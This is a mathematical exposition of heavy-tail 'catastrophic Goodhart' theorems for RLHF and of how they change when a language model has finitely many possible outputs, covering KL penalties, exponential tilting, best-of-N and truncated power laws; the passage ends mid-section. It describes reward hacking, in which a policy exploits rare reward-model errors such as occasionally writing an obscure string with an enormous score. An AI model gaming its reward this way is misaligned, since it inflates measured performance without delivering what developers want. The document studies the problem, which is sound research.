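# What heavy-tail results mean for language models with finite output spaces

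## What do the heavy-tail results say about optimizing an imperfect reward?

The heavy-tail results are theorems about optimizing a machine learning system against an imperfect measure of what its developers want. In these theorems, the outcome of hard optimization depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. If such errors are rare enough, the system can keep improving by the true standard, but if they are somewhat more common, the measured score can rise without limit with no improvement by that standard. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved versions that apply to language models and named the bad case after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

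### Language models, proxy rewards and the KL penalty

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A sampling program draws one token, appends it and repeats until it draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn, so for theoretical purposes a language model is a probability distribution over token sequences. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup, with a finite set of sequences of bounded length. The distribution before any optimization is the base policy, π0. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability.

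In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgments of a model's outputs and train a reward model to predict those judgments as a single score. They then train the language model to produce outputs with high scores. This score is the proxy reward, U. An output's true value, V, is how well it gives the developers what they actually want, and the error, X, is the difference U − V. The equation U = V + X is therefore true by definition, and any results depend on further assumptions about how V and X vary over outputs and whether they vary together.

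Developers usually do not maximize U alone. A reward model is most trustworthy on text that resembles its training data, so they charge the policy for moving away from π0. They measure the movement by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence,

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π0(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose π0 gives some output a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always produces this output lies log(1000), or about 6.9 nats, from the base policy. This quantity, log(1/p) for an event of probability p, is the event's surprisal. A policy that produces the same output 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like π0, is only 0.014 nats away. The formula averages over the new policy's own outputs, so a drastic change in something the new policy seldom does adds little. The proof of the main theorem rests on this.

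Training then aims to maximize E[U] − β·KL(π‖π0), with the expectation taken under π. The KL penalty coefficient β is a price: so many units of reward per nat. The best policy has an explicit form,

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z, the average of exp(U/β) under the base policy, makes the probabilities sum to one. Each output keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. This operation is exponential tilting. A short proof comes from Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. For any policy π, the penalized objective equals β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only between identical distributions, so π* is the unique maximum. The argument needs Z to be finite, which, as Dymetman notes, is automatic when the set of outputs is finite or the reward has an upper bound.

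The tilt can be abrupt. Let the base policy give probability 90% to an output with reward 0, 9.9% to one with reward 1, and 0.1% to one with reward 5. At β = 1 the tilt raises the third output from 0.1% to 11%. At β = 0.5 it raises it to 93%. In the limits, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them, a very large β leaves the policy close to the base policy, and as β goes to zero the policy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs that the base policy can produce at all. Real training algorithms only approximate π*. (Notation varies: Dandapanthula and colleagues write β for the reciprocal of the price, so that their tilt reads exp(β × reward).)

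### Heavy and light tails

If a reward has no upper bound, whether Z is finite depends on the reward's survival function, F̄(t), which is the probability under the base policy that the reward exceeds t. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its survival function decays more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. In the notation of Kwa and colleagues, e^(at)·F̄(t) goes to infinity as t does, for every a > 0. Otherwise the distribution is light-tailed.

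In terms of surprisal, a tail is heavy exactly when the surprisal of the event "reward above t", which is log(1/F̄(t)) nats, grows more slowly than any rising straight line through the origin. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the surprisal is t itself, so the exponential is on the boundary and counts as light. For a standard Gaussian, it grows roughly as t²/2. For a Pareto distribution, or power law, with survival function t^(−3), it is 3·log t. Raising t from 10 to 100 increases the surprisal from 10 to 100 nats for the exponential, from 53 to about 5,005 for the Gaussian, and from 6.9 to only 13.8 for the Pareto.

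A heavy-tailed distribution can have a finite mean and variance, as the Pareto distribution above does. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) work with tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), up to a scale factor. These tails are heavy for any θ below 1, although all their moments are finite.

*Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) uses an equivalent definition, in which a variable X is light-tailed if the average of e^(aX) is finite for some a > 0, and heavy-tailed if it is infinite for every a > 0. With a = 1/β, that average is the normalizer Z. So when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every KL penalty coefficient β, however large. The tilted policy then does not exist, and the training objective has no maximum.

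Whether a distribution is heavy-tailed depends only on how its survival function behaves as t goes to infinity, so any finite stretch of that function, however long, is compatible with both a heavy and a light tail.

### Any reward at almost no divergence

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues concerns distributions of numbers. If Q is a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, then for any M, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, there is a distribution P whose mean is above M and whose KL divergence from Q is below ε.

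The proof constructs P by shifting Q to have mean zero and then reweighting it, using a number c larger than M and a threshold t larger than c. Under Q, the values above t have a tiny total probability, F̄(t). P raises that total to c/t and lowers the total probability below t to compensate, keeping the relative probabilities within each part the same.

The mean rises by roughly c or more, because the construction moves a probability of about c/t from ordinary values to values above t, and c/t times t is c. (The finite mean of Q matters at this step. It guarantees that t·F̄(t) shrinks to zero, so that the probability already above t is negligible beside c/t.)

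The KL divergence has two terms because the ratio of new to old probability takes only two values, one on each side of t. The term for the lower part vanishes as t grows. The term for the upper part is (c/t)·log[(c/t)/F̄(t)], which is at most c/t times the surprisal of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, the surprisal becomes negligible relative to t as t grows, so the KL divergence falls to zero while the gain stays at c or above.

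With c = 10, the same construction raises mean reward by about 10 for the exponential and the Gaussian and by about 15 for the Pareto. The three distributions require the following KL divergences, in nats.

| Threshold t | Pareto, F̄(t) = t^(−3) | Exponential, mean 1 | Standard Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |

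With an exponential tail, the KL divergence never drops much below c, and with a Gaussian tail it increases as the threshold t rises. For some heavy tails, a single family of policies can make the mean reward grow without bound. Kwa and colleagues give an example using Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, where they raise the probability of exceeding t to 1/t^0.8 instead of a multiple of 1/t.

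The weakness is specific to KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues restate the theorem and propose constraining Rényi divergence of order above 1 instead. This divergence averages a power of the probability ratio, so it gives much more weight to rare, very large ratios. At order 2, the values in the table's Pareto column would be 9.2, 11.5 and 13.8, rising with t instead of falling.

Theorem 1 takes a limit in t, which requires outcomes above every finite threshold. If Q had a maximum, the construction would have to stop there, at whatever KL divergence it had reached.

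Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, where Q is light-tailed. A bound on the KL divergence then bounds the mean of P, and as the divergence goes to zero, the mean of P approaches the mean of Q. This holds because an exponential tilt of Q reaches any given mean with the least divergence, and a light tail keeps the normalizing constant of a mild tilt finite. For a standard Gaussian, a divergence of d nats can raise the mean by at most √(2d), so 0.02 nats can raise it by at most 0.2. The same divergence raised the mean of the Pareto distribution by 15. Theorem 2 applies to both bounded and unbounded variables.

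Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models. Kwa and colleagues treat text generation as a deterministic decision process in which each action appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. They multiply the probability of every sequence with reward above t by one common factor, and that of every other sequence by another. Sequences with equal reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and original distributions over sequences equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions over rewards, which by Theorem 1 can be made as small as desired. The new distribution's conditional probabilities give the exact token-by-token probabilities that produce it. The theorem applies when the reward of text written by the base policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. This requires infinitely many possible texts, with no upper bound on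 their rewards. But the paper's description of RLHF has every text end at an end marker or above a certain length, which, read literally, allows only finitely many texts.

Theorems 2 and 3 together give the main result, Corollary 1. Suppose true value V is light-tailed under the base policy π0, and the error X makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed. Then there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity while their KL divergence from π0 goes to zero. By Theorem 2, their true value must then return to the base policy's level. This is called catastrophic Goodhart, but only in the sense that optimization achieves nothing, since true value ends no lower than it started. The argument does not require V and X to be independent. Such policies are also hard to distinguish from π0 by observation, because they write what π0 would write except when they occasionally produce an output with an enormous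 score.

The corollary establishes that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues call them one family of high-performing policies among others. With a fixed KL penalty weight β, they think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would grow together, in which case true value might grow as well. They expect trouble in two other setups. In the first, the average reward enters the objective through a bounded function such as a sigmoid, so beyond some point only the KL term can improve. In the second, developers cap the divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it near a target, which is a common practice. For the capped case, they offer a plausibility argument, without proof, based on a toy model in which training can adjust the quality of ordinary answers, how often the policy exploits an error, and how large the exploited errors are. Once the average reward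 is already large, giving up quality to make room for larger errors raises the average reward more than exploiting errors less often.

### Light-tailed, independent errors

Theorem 4 is the optimistic counterpart. If V and X are both light-tailed, V has no upper bound, and U has a continuous distribution, then the true value of the optimal policy π* goes to infinity as β goes to zero. V and X must also be independent under the base policy, a condition that Kwa and colleagues state in their discussion but not in the theorem itself.

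Because V and X are independent and exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), the tilt acts on V and X separately. V therefore ends up with exactly the distribution it would have if the developers had optimized V itself with the same β. Under the theorem's assumptions V has no upper bound, so its average grows without limit as β falls. If V and X are Gaussian with equal variance, for instance, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in true value, at any β.

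This result relies on three idealizations: the limit in β, an unbounded V and a continuous U. Continuity seems unnecessary, because the published proof uses it to split outcomes at the median of U, and the factorization just described does without it. The limit in β needs slightly more than the stated hypotheses. An exponential error with mean 1 is light-tailed, but Z is infinite for every β of 1 or less, so there is no optimal policy whose true value could grow. Tails lighter than every exponential, such as Gaussian tails, avoid this problem.

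### Selecting on a high score

The remaining two theorems drop the KL penalty and treat optimization as selection, which draws outputs from the base policy and keeps only those with U above a threshold t. Kwa and colleagues suggest this as a model of an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. The theorems concern how the average V of the kept outputs changes as t goes to infinity.

In Theorem 5, the average of V after selection returns to its unconditional average, so selection does not improve V on average. The theorem requires that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean, and that the tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. X must also be subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent copies of X exceeds a high level about twice as often as a single copy does. When the sum is very large, it is almost certainly because one of the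 two copies is very large on its own. This condition is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, but power laws and log-normal distributions both satisfy it.

The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges and shows that only ordinary values matter in the limit. For those, the result depends on how much a little extra V raises an output's chance of clearing the threshold. If the threshold t is 1,000, an output with V = 2 needs an error of at least 998, while one with V = 0 needs at least 1,000. Under the Pareto distribution above, the output with V = 2 is only 0.6% more likely to clear the threshold, so clearing it gives almost no information about V. Under an exponential error with mean 1, that output is about 7.4 times as likely to clear it, and under a standard Gaussian error, about e^1998 times as likely.

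Theorem 6 gives the reverse conclusion for errors whose tails fall off very fast. If V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and the ratio F̄(t+1)/F̄(t) for the error goes to zero, then the average of V among outputs that pass the threshold t goes to infinity as t does. A Gaussian error meets the tail condition. An exponential error falls between the two theorems because its ratio stays at 1/e and it is not subexponential. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) later treated this intermediate case for a true value with an upper bound and found a plateau. Theorems 5 and 6 both take t to infinity, which requires outputs with U above every threshold.

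Kwa and colleagues trust their independence assumption least, writing that it seems to fail in practice, and they show that a natural weaker assumption is not enough. Let V be a standard Gaussian. When V lies between −1 and 1, let the error be Gaussian with mean zero and variance 4; otherwise let it be zero. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. But a very high score almost always comes from a large error on an output with a mediocre V, so the average V among outputs with very high scores stays finite. They give the limit of this average as 0, but it is 1, because selection still favors the upper end of the interval. Their point stands, since independent errors with the same variance would have sent the average to infinity. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) does not assume independence, and in its results too, the outcome depends on how the error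 is coupled to the goal as well as on how heavy the tails are.

Dependence between error and true value also helps explain two findings that seem to conflict. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023 that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually lowers true value. Kwa and colleagues tested open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, but light-tailed errors that are independent of true value should not produce such a decline. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors were probably not independent, and that light tails alone guarantee little.

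### The footnote on finite sets

All of this mathematics allows rewards with no upper limit. In a footnote to their experiments, Kwa and colleagues concede that a distribution over a finite set is bounded and so cannot be heavy-tailed in the technical sense, and that a model with a finite context window has only finitely many possible inputs. The first point follows from the definition, because the survival function is zero above the highest reward in the set, and zero is below every decaying exponential.

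They instead call a reward or an error "effectively heavy-tailed" if its values get large enough and some heavy-tailed law describes it well across the range it can take. They do not specify how large the values must be, how good the fit must be, or over what range, and they prove no version of the theorems for such distributions. Elsewhere in the paper they remark that a light-tailed or bounded reward function can prevent catastrophic Goodhart. Every reward on a finite set of texts is bounded, so taken literally, the remark would rule out catastrophic Goodhart for every language model with a length limit, including one whose reward model gives some obscure string a score of a billion.

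## What changes when the set of possible outputs is finite?

A language model with a length limit has a finite set of possible outputs, so their rewards have a maximum. The pessimistic heavy-tail theorems therefore don't apply to it, and neither do most of the optimistic ones. But that maximum can be so large that its existence makes little practical difference.

### Counting the texts

With a vocabulary of K tokens and at most L tokens per text, there are 1 + K + K² + … + K^L possible texts, which is only slightly more than K^L when K is large. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 400 tokens give about 10^2000 texts. Kwa and colleagues mention "more than 10^2000" sequences as too many to search. Their own search used 133-token inputs, which would reach that number only with a vocabulary of about 10^15 tokens, so the figure fits longer texts. If a policy chose among 10^2000 texts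 with equal probability, each text would have a surprisal of about 4,605 nats.

Let H be the highest reward among the texts that the base policy π0 can produce, and let the range R be H minus the lowest reward. The survival function is a step function that falls to exactly zero at H. The average of exp(aU) under π0 is at most exp(aH) for every a > 0, so the normalizer Z is finite and the optimal policy π* exists for every β > 0, even if the rewards follow a power law up to H.

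Once π* exists, its reward gain has an exact formula, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*:

E[U] under π* − E[U] under π0 = β · [KL(π*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π*)].

The logarithm of π*(y)/π0(y) is U(y)/β − log Z. Its average is KL(π*‖π0) under π* and −KL(π0‖π*) under π0. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels log Z, so the difference in average U between π* and π0 is β times the sum of the two divergences. The paper puts no restriction on the distribution of the reward, but if the reward is heavy-tailed, there is no optimal policy and the formula does not apply. This exception cannot occur when the set of outputs is finite.

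The range of the reward also limits how much the tilted policy can raise the mean reward at a given β. As 1/β rises from zero, the mean reward grows at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under that policy. A quantity confined to an interval of length R has a variance of at most R²/4, so the total gain is at most R²/(4β). This bound is tighter than the obvious limit of R only when β is more than R/4.

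### How much reward a small divergence can buy

A second bound holds for every policy, optimal or not. It uses the total variation distance between π and π0, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one event. To turn π0 into π, one has to move exactly that much probability from some outputs to others. No move can raise the reward by more than R, so the gain is at most R times the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality states that this distance is at most √(KL/2). Together,

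gain ≤ R · √(KL(π‖π0)/2).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the same bound with the largest absolute reward in place of the range: max|U| · √(2·KL). The two bounds are equal if the rewards extend equally far above and below zero. For rewards between zero and some maximum, the range version is half as large. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) uses the same two steps to limit the damage from optimizing against an imperfect automated verifier.

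The table gives the largest gain that the bound allows.

| KL divergence (nats) | Range 10 | Range 1,000 | Range one billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 707 | 707 million |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 71 | 71 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.07 | 7.1 | 7.1 million |
| 0.000001 | 0.007 | 0.71 | 707,000 |

In every column, the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. Under Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues, a policy can achieve any gain M at any divergence ε, but on a finite set this is impossible once ε is below 2M²/R². The policies in Corollary 1, whose proxy reward goes to infinity as their divergence goes to zero, cannot exist for a language model with a length limit. Theorem 2, which covers light tails, applies to every such model.

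The inequality also implies that an exploit that gains g at d nats needs a range of at least g/√(d/2). The Pareto distribution in the earlier table gained about 15 at 0.02 nats, which requires a range of only about 150. A gain of 10 at a millionth of a nat would require a range of at least about 14,000.

The bound is only an upper limit, so the last column does not prove that such gains are achievable. To find an achievable gain, suppose the obscure string with a score of a billion has probability 10^−2000 under the base policy π0, and every other text scores between 0 and 10. A policy that writes this string once in a million times, and otherwise behaves like π0, gains about 1,000 in mean reward with a divergence of 0.0046 nats from π0. This gain is far below the 48 million that the bound allows at that divergence, because the bound ignores how improbable the string is. But a gain of 1,000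 is huge when ordinary text scores at most 10, and getting it at such a small divergence is catastrophic Goodhart in practice, though not by the formal definition. If the policy writes the string once in a billion times instead, the gain falls to about 1 and the divergence to 0.0000046 nats. The gain now shrinks along with the divergence, whereas with an unbounded heavy tail the policy could always keep the gain large by switching to a higher-scoring string.

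At 2 nats and above, the bound adds nothing to the fact that the gain cannot exceed the range. Ordinary amounts of optimization exceed 2 nats. Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its divergence from π0 is commonly given as log N − (N−1)/N, which passes 2 nats at N = 20. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this formula is an upper limit and that it overstates the true divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely single output. For long texts, δ is usually tiny, so the formula is nearly exact.

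Mroueh also proves a bound that depends on the spread of the reward instead of its range. If the reward is sub-Gaussian, meaning that for some σ the average of exp(λ(U − mean)) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ, then the gain is at most σ√(2·KL). A reward confined to an interval of length R is always sub-Gaussian with σ = R/2, which gives the Pinsker bound again. Every reward on a finite set is therefore sub-Gaussian, but the bound is weak unless σ is small. In the example of the billion-point string, the smallest valid σ is about 10 million, although the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy is at most about 5.

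### The reassuring theorems fail too

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues, in which true value V goes to infinity as β goes to zero, assumes that V is unbounded and U is continuous. With finitely many possible texts, V has a maximum and U takes finitely many values, so both assumptions fail and V cannot go to infinity. Theorem 6, the corresponding result for selection above a threshold t, also assumes that V is unbounded. Even Theorem 5, the pessimistic result for selection, no longer applies once t exceeds H, because no outputs are left to average over.

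A finite set of outputs is a bigger obstacle to applying the heavy-tail results than an upper bound on V. Gui and colleagues assume a bounded true value and add an independent error with a continuous distribution. With Gaussian errors, the average true value of an output rises to the maximum possible as its score goes to infinity, which is a sensible replacement for "V goes to infinity". With power-law errors, that average falls back to the base policy's average, so the contrast between light and heavy tails remains. But the errors must have positive density everywhere, so that every score, however high, remains possible, and errors on a finite set of texts cannot satisfy that.

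If the true value V and the error X are exactly independent on a finite set of outputs, hard enough optimization ends at the best true value, however the errors are distributed. Independence requires the base policy to give positive probability to some output with both the highest true value and the largest error, and such an output has the highest proxy reward. But exact independence is a very strong condition here. If every text has a different error, for example, the error identifies the text and so determines V. Independence could then hold only if V were the same for every text.

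### Where optimization ends

When the set of possible outputs is finite, we can determine the exact result of unlimited optimization. Let M be the set of outputs with the highest reward, H, let m be the probability of M under the base policy, and let g be the gap between H and the next-highest reward.

Under exponential tilting, the outputs outside M contribute at most (1−m)·exp((H−g)/β) to the normalizer Z, while those in M contribute m·exp(H/β). The odds of an output outside M are therefore at most

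((1−m)/m) · exp(−g/β),

which goes to zero as β does. All outputs in M have the same reward, so the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their proportions unchanged. The limit is the base policy restricted to M. If a single text has the highest reward, the policy ends up writing only that text.

Best-of-N has the same limit. Beirami and colleagues give its exact probabilities for a finite set of outputs with distinct rewards. Best-of-N returns an output y with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N, where F(y) is the probability that one draw from the base policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. For an output outside M, F(y) and F⁻(y) are both below 1, so the probability of returning it goes to 0 as N grows. The probability of returning a top-scoring output is 1 − (1−m)^N, which goes to 1. If several outputs share the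 highest reward and best-of-N breaks ties at random among its draws, those outputs keep the same relative probabilities as under π0.

In this limit the divergence from π0 is log(1/m), which is finite, whereas the usual best-of-N formula grows without bound. Beirami and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has two equally likely outputs, with rewards 0 and 1. As N increases, best-of-N soon returns the better output almost every time, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats.

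Capping the divergence gives the same result. Zhang and colleagues prove, for Rényi divergence, that the base policy restricted to M is optimal when the cap is at least log(1/m). The same holds for KL divergence, because the restricted policy multiplies every probability in M by 1/m, so its divergence from π0 is log(1/m) under either measure. They call this case degenerate because m is usually zero in continuous problems. For a language model with a length limit, m is always positive, so some finite cap is large enough.

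The shape of the tail does not affect this limit. Replacing every reward U with exp(U), or with any other increasing function of U, can make a light-looking tail look heavy, but M stays the same. As Gui and colleagues point out, best-of-N depends only on the ranking of the scores, so its output stays the same at every N. Under a KL penalty, the replacement changes how the policy approaches the limit as β falls, but not the limit itself. True value converges to the base policy's average of V over M, which no assumption about tails determines.

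Getting close to the limit can require an extremely large N or an extremely small β. If m is 10^−2000, best-of-N needs about 0.7 × 10^2000 draws for an even chance of returning a top-scoring text. With a gap of 1 between the two highest rewards, the bound on the odds guarantees that M has a probability of at least one half only when β is below about 0.0002.

### Texts without a length limit

The mathematics of language models does not require a length limit, which is usually a setting of the sampling program or the context window. Without a limit, there are infinitely many finite texts, although one can still number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. A program that samples until it draws an end marker might never stop. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, call a model tight if it stops with probability 1. A model is tight exactly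 when its probabilities of stopping at each step, given that it has not stopped earlier, add up to infinity over all steps, or when one of them equals 1.

In one of their examples, a small recurrent network stops at step t with probability 1/(e^t + 1). These probabilities shrink so fast that the network produces a finite text only about 70% of the time. A second network stops with probability 1/(t+1), which is enough to make it tight. But the chance that it is still running after t steps is also 1/(t+1), so the length of its texts follows a power law. If the reward were the square root of the length, it would exceed s with probability about 1/s². That reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, so Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues would apply in full.

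Most current language models are Transformers, and Du and colleagues prove that every Transformer of fixed depth is tight. The vectors from which it computes its next-token probabilities stay within one bounded region, however long the text is. The probability of the end marker therefore never falls below some constant c > 0, and the probability of a text longer than t tokens is at most (1−c)^t. This makes length light-tailed, but a reward that grows faster than length can still be heavy-tailed. For example, if the survival function of length is exactly exponential, the square of the length is heavy-tailed. Without a length limit, the theorems can apply only if the reward can keep rising as texts get longer.

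### Limits on the score itself

A typical reward model is a Transformer with a linear layer on top that turns its final vector into a score. Mroueh calls such rewards "unbounded by construction", since a linear function has no maximum over all vectors. But the final vector cannot take every value, and the resulting bound on the reward is easy to derive when the model ends with a normalization layer.

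Let d be the number of entries in the vector. The normalization layer divides the entries by their root-mean-square size, in some versions after subtracting their mean. The result is a vector z whose squared entries add up to at most d, so its length is at most √d. The layer then multiplies each entry by a constant learned in training and may add another constant, and the linear layer takes a weighted sum. All of this combines into score = a·z + b, where training has fixed the vector a and the number b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

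|score − b| ≤ ‖a‖ · √d,

and the range of the score is at most 2‖a‖√d for texts of any length.

For d = 4,096, no score can be more than 64‖a‖ from b. If the vectors z pointed in random directions, scores would have a standard deviation of about ‖a‖, and the ceiling would be 64 standard deviations from the center. The Pinsker bound would then allow a gain of up to 12.8 standard deviations at 0.02 nats, compared with 0.2 for a Gaussian reward. A trained model's vectors do not point in random directions. If its ordinary scores have a standard deviation smaller than ‖a‖, the ceiling is even more standard deviations away.

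Du and colleagues proved that a Transformer's final vectors stay within a bounded region. The proof also applies to reward models, so a linear score is bounded at every text length, even without a final normalization layer. These rewards would be bounded even if the set of texts were infinite. The bound applies to one score per text, but if developers add up a score for every step of a solution, the possible range grows with the number of steps.

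Number formats also limit rewards, usually at a far higher value. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, and in the standard format with eight exponent bits the finite ones stay below 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Over a range that large, the Pinsker bound rules out nothing of practical interest. The format's more noticeable effect is to force ties. If 10^2000 texts share 4.3 billion possible scores, then on average more than 10^1990 texts have each score. With that many texts, the assumption of distinct rewards, which Beirami and colleagues describe as fairly non-restrictive, cannot hold.

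Developers can also impose a bound themselves. Kwa and colleagues cite the clipping of score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1. They warn that clipping would misdirect a stock-trading agent by removing its incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

### Random returns

In the trading example, profit depends on the market as well as the agent's text. The same order can earn widely different amounts, so realized returns can be unbounded and heavy-tailed even though the number of possible orders is finite. The theorem for language models covers this case because Kwa and colleagues require only that the same final text always has the same distribution of returns, and they rank texts by average return in their proof.

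That choice matters because a policy affects how likely an order is to be placed, but not how likely that order is to make a profit. The policy's expected return is an average, over finitely many texts, of each text's mean return. If all these means are finite, the Pinsker bound applies with R equal to the difference between the highest and the lowest. The hypothesis of Theorem 3 concerns how mean returns vary across texts, so a heavy tail in realized profits does not satisfy it.

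The same reasoning applies to an agent that reads the results of its actions as it goes, provided there are finitely many possible records of what it wrote and read. The probability of each record is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and the environment's responses. The environment's factors cancel in the ratio of a record's probabilities under two policies, so the divergence between the two distributions over records comes only from differences in the agent's choices. Given a complete record, the mean return does not depend on the policy, so the bound holds as before.

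The argument fails if some record has an infinite mean return or if episodes can run without limit. It also doesn't cover agents with continuous actions or sensor readings, because their set of possible records is infinite. It doesn't apply to selection on realized returns either. Someone who places N orders and keeps the most profitable one selects for luck, and with heavy-tailed profits the best result keeps growing with N, even if all N orders were identical.

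## How can a bounded reward behave as if its tail were heavy?

The formal definition of a heavy tail concerns only the limit as the threshold t goes to infinity, but sampling from or training a language model involves finite thresholds, sample sizes and penalties. At these finite values, a bounded reward can be practically indistinguishable from an unbounded, heavy-tailed one. Statisticians call behavior in this range, before a limit theorem takes hold, pre-asymptotic.

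### Power laws with a maximum

The simplest example is the truncated Pareto distribution. Start from the survival function t^(−3) for t ≥ 1, remove everything above a maximum H, and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. The result is

F̄(t) = (t^(−3) − H^(−3)) / (1 − H^(−3)).

For large H, this is almost exactly the original survival function multiplied by 1 − (t/H)³. If H is one million, it is 0.1% below the original at t = 100,000, 12.5% below at 500,000 and 73% below at 900,000. The truncated distribution follows the power law over five orders of magnitude, and its maximum has a noticeable effect only in the sixth. A draw above 100,000 has a probability of about 10^−15.

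Another way to cut a power law is to move all the probability above H to H itself, as clipping a reward does. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) mention this option in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, but they prefer a smooth transformation that leaves no abrupt edge. The choice makes little difference far below H.

The table gives the median of the highest value among N independent draws, with and without the cut at one million.

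| Draws N | Pareto without a maximum | Truncated Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 113 | 113 |
| 10^12 | 11,300 | 11,300 |
| 10^15 | 113,000 | 113,000 |
| 10^18 | 1.13 million | 839,000 |
| 10^21 | 11.3 million | 999,800 |

Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010), in *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world*, give a criterion for when a truncated tail still counts as heavy. They let the cutoff H grow with the sample size N and look at N·F̄(H), the expected number of draws that would have exceeded H without truncation. They call the truncation soft if this number goes to zero, in which case the tail still counts as heavy, and hard if it goes to infinity. Whether a tail with a given cutoff counts as heavy therefore depends on the number of draws.

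Soft truncation, which replaces every value above H with H, changes a sample of N draws only if at least one draw exceeds H. The probability of that is at most N·F̄(H). The same bound applies to any procedure that uses only those N draws, including best-of-N. For 1,000 draws from the distribution above, this probability is at most 10^−15. The argument does not extend to the exact optimum under a KL penalty, because exponential tilting can put a large weight on outputs near H that no sample of feasible size would contain.

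### Sums that are slow to become Gaussian

By the central limit theorem, the sum of n independent draws from a bounded distribution approaches a Gaussian as n grows. The sum is usually close to Gaussian after about ten draws. In *Modeling of Financial Data*, Mantegna and Stanley describe the truncated Lévy flight, which they introduced in 1994, as an exception to this fast convergence.

A Lévy stable distribution with index α below 2 has power-law tails with exponent α and infinite variance. The sum of n draws from it has the same shape as a single draw but is wider by a factor of n^(1/α), whereas a sum of draws with finite variance widens only as √n. Mantegna and Stanley set the density to zero beyond a cutoff ℓ in both directions. This makes the variance finite, so the sum eventually becomes approximately Gaussian, but for α between 1 and 2 this takes around A·ℓ^α draws, where A depends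 only on α. If α is 1.5 and the cutoff is 10,000 times the scale of the distribution, ℓ^α is one million.

The crossover agrees with the criterion for soft and hard truncation. A single draw exceeds ℓ with probability proportional to ℓ^(−α), so it takes about ℓ^α draws before the cutoff affects one. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky prove that for α below 2, suitably rescaled sums keep their stable limit under soft truncation and become Gaussian under hard truncation. *Financial Modeling and Option Theory with the Truncated Levy Process* describes an intermediate stage in which the center of the distribution is already Gaussian and widens as √n, gradually replacing the power-law tails on either side.

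Mantegna and Stanley found this pattern in the S&P 500 stock index from 1984 to 1989. They measured how the peak of the distribution of price changes falls as the time interval lengthens. Between 1 and 1,000 trading minutes, the peak fell as the interval to the power −0.71, compared with −0.5 for a Gaussian. The measured exponent corresponds to an α of 1.40. Over longer intervals the distribution gradually became Gaussian. The one-minute changes matched a Lévy curve across almost three orders of magnitude and then fell off roughly exponentially. The model doesn't reproduce the bursts of volatility in the data, so treating the price changes as independent draws is only an approximation.

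Developers estimate a policy's mean score by averaging rewards over a batch. If the reward had a truncated Lévy tail, the error in that average would look Gaussian only for batches larger than the crossover. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) proposes a measure of fat-tailedness based on this kind of finite-sample behavior. The measure runs from 0 for a Gaussian to 1 for the fattest tails, and it requires a finite mean, which every bounded reward has.

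### Quantities whose mean only looks infinite

If a power law has an exponent of 1 or less, its mean is infinite. The sample average then never settles as the sample grows, because the largest observation keeps making up a substantial share of the total. Statisticians often use the shape parameter ξ, which is the reciprocal of the exponent, and the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

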